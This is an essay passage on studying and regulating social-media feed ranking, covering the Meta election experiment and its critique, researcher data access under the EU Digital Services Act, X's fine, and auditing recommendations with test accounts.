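Experiments run with a company's help can be much larger. For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users chronological feeds and left others with the usual ranking. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with chronological feeds spent less time in the apps and, on Facebook, saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

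Many readers took this as good news about Facebook's algorithm. But the ranking that autumn differed slightly from normal, because Facebook was demoting more posts under its emergency measures for the election. In September 2024 *Science* published a critique by a group led by Chhandak Bagchi, who argued that the measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds during the experiment and that the original paper had not accounted for this.

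Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of a ranked feed and 4% of a chronological one, so ranking increases their share. Emergency demotions then cut the ranked figure to 3% but have little effect on the chronological feed, which doesn't use scores. An experiment run while the demotions were in place would correctly find less misinformation in the ranked feed, but a reader would wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from it.

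The experiment's comparison is still valid for the feeds people had at the time, because participants were randomly assigned. The criticism weakens the case for applying the results to the years before and after those three months, but it doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes. The study also has the other limitation, since it switched off the ranking for people whose feeds had been ranked for years.

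This problem was also harder for outsiders to see than most flaws in a study, because they had to know what Facebook had changed during the experiment, and when. A public log of major ranking changes would have let any reader spot the overlap. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, described its arrangement with Meta as "independence by permission". He considered the research sound but didn't think the arrangement should be a model for future work, because Meta had so much influence over what the academics could study.

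### Who gets the data

European law offers a way to do such research without relying on a company's goodwill. Since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, vetted researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data under the Digital Services Act. Bekavac and Mayer note that the act's data access rules don't mention source code, but don't exclude it either. They suggest requesting the information they couldn't obtain themselves, such as the values of the ranking weights, the definitions of Grok's labels, and a sample of the labels it has stored.

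A precise request is harder to refuse than a general one for "the algorithm", and it makes confidential information easier to protect. For example, X could let researchers use a secure system to compare scores with the check mark on and off, without giving them the model or anyone's reading history.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data they were entitled to. The fine also covered the design of the blue check mark, which looked like proof of identity but required only a subscription, and shortcomings in X's public archive of advertisements. None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts, but the first affects research on ranking because researchers who can't collect posts at scale can't measure which ones the feed favours.

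X has published far more code than its competitors, but it has also broken a law on access to data. I think the data would be more useful to most researchers. With data on what people saw, they can find a pattern and then look for its cause. The code contains thousands of possible causes, and researchers can't tell from it which ones had an effect.

### Supervising results without knowing the cause

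A regulator could supervise some outcomes without any explanation of the model. It might create test accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds, have them watch a few videos about dieting, and count how many of the next 200 recommendations are on the same subject. If the share exceeded a published limit, the platform would have to reduce it but could choose how, much as environmental agencies measure a factory's emissions and leave the engineering to its owner. The regulator could also repeat the tests if the model changed every week, whereas a written explanation would go out of date.

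Auditing with test accounts works when people can agree on what a bad result is and measure it. It works less well for rare harms and for harms to people whose habits the accounts don't imitate. It also can't help a person who wants to know why one post reached them or why their own post reached nobody.

Political balance is a harder case because people don't agree on what the right balance is. Twitter found that its ranking favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries it studied, but a regulator could not simply have ordered it to amplify both sides equally. One side may have posted more, or written posts that more people wanted to read, and government quotas for political views would be more alarming than the ranking they were meant to correct.

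The right response depends on what caused the skew. If it came from a boost for paying subscribers, the company could remove the boost immediately, and a court might hold the company responsible for it. Bekavac and Mayer point out that American and European law protect platforms from liability for what users post, but not for the platforms' own design decisions. If the skew came from what users chose to share, there might be nothing to correct. An experiment on the feed can detect the skew, but telling these causes apart requires access to the weights and the model, or a company willing to change one setting and let outsiders measure the result.
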